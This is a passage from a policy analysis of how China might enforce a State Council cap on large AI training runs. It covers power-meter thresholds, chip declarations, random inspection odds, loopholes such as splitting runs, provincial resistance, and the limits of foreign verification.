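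There are reasons to doubt that provinces would comply with a limit on training clusters. In 2021 they acted on quantities that the NDRC could read from energy statistics, and no such statistic exists for training. The Fuzhou mine survived for years because the city's most powerful official protected it. Beijing's instructions on AI also conflict, since the planners who would enforce a limit are telling provinces to build more computing as fast as possible. A provincial leader could reasonably conclude that the limit was a temporary campaign and wait for it to pass, as the rationing did.

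Central pressure would probably work against large undeclared sites, because the grid companies can find them without local help and a province would be taking a great risk by protecting one. It would be much less effective against a declared site that misreported its use, because a city official could believe an operator who called a training run "inference", or could choose not to ask.

### A workable rule

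Suppose the State Council banned any training run above 10²⁵ calculations, about the size of LongCat-2.0, without central permission. A regulation to enforce the ban could have four parts:

1. It would apply to any data center whose peak load passes 10 megawatts, and to smaller sites if one owner or tenant uses more than 10 megawatts across all of them.
2. Operators would declare the type, number and serial numbers of their AI chips and the name of every large tenant. Tenants would declare planned runs above the limit and keep logs of how they used the chips.
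3. Each month, central officials would compare the declarations with readings from the grid companies.
4. Inspectors from another province would visit sites chosen at random, as well as any with unexplained readings.

The 10-megawatt threshold is close to the one for provincial energy reviews, so most of the files already exist. At 30 percent efficiency, the 5,000 or so Ascend 910Cs at a 10-megawatt site would need a little over three months to reach 10²⁵ calculations. The threshold is too high for Nvidia's best chips, because a 3-megawatt site full of GB300s could reach the same total in under three months. Officials would need a separate, lower threshold for such chips, based on the number of chips at a site. They would also have to lower the power threshold regularly as chips become more efficient.

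Comparing declarations with meter readings requires a margin of error, which determines how much an operator can hide. If officials ignored gaps below 15 percent, a 20-megawatt site could conceal 3 megawatts, or about 1,500 Huawei chips, while a 200-megawatt site could conceal 15,000. A fixed margin of 3 megawatts would hold both sites to the same limit, but it is only 1.5 percent of the larger site's load, and estimates of power per chip are much less accurate than that. Large sites would need a separate meter for each hall, with readings that go to the grid company instead of staying with the operator.

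Random inspections are better at finding hidden chips than at catching a training run in progress. Suppose 400 sites come under the rule and inspectors visit 40 of them each month. A site that has understated its chips has a 72 percent chance of a visit within a year, and the chips will probably still be there. A seven-week run has only a 16 percent chance of a visit before it ends. Raising that to 50 percent would take about 140 visits a month. Inspectors therefore need the usage logs, so that a visit in December can examine what the chips did in August. Operators could falsify the logs too, but the logs would have to match load curves that the grid company had already recorded.

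### Testing the rule

A compliant company would find most of the rule easy to follow. If it trained models at the 100-megawatt site, it would declare 55,600 Ascend 910Cs, name itself as the user and apply for permission before each large run. The hard part would be deciding what counts as one run. A developer planning a model the size of Kimi K3, at 2.4 × 10²⁵ calculations, could train it in three stages of 8 × 10²⁴, each continuing from the last, and keep each stage below the limit. To prevent this, the rule would have to count all the computing that went into a model, including the later training that resembles inference. A compliant company would also want a clear definition before it spent months on a run that officials might stop.

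The limit would be harder to enforce in a reluctant province. Its officials might warn the operator before a visit, accept a false description of the tenant or delay forwarding the declarations. The central government could bypass them by getting meter readings from State Grid or China Southern, which both answer to it. The most important exception is Inner Mongolia, whose regional government owns the grid company that supplies the Horinger zone. Giving inspectors the right to read meters themselves would partly solve this. Undeclared chips would probably be found within a year or so. If the operator declared the chips but misreported the training, inspectors would have to notice it in the logs, and the province could still dispute the definition.

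The rule would fail against a secret state project unless the country's top leaders wanted it to apply. Such a project has no energy-review file, and its operator could cite secrecy laws to refuse both the declaration and the visit. The grid company's managers might have orders not to discuss the site's power use. The leaders could set up a separate classified registry with its own cleared inspectors, but the military or security agency running the project would have to obey the limit only as long as the leaders put the limit ahead of the project.

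Other governments face that problem with every site, since they would have to trust Beijing to keep the records and disclose all of them. A confidential list could be accurate for 400 commercial data centers and omit the one that mattered most. Beijing might also withhold entries to keep Washington from learning who holds restricted Nvidia chips. A foreign government would need evidence from outside China's control, such as satellite images and chip makers' sales records. It would also need the right to send its own inspectors to sites of its choice.
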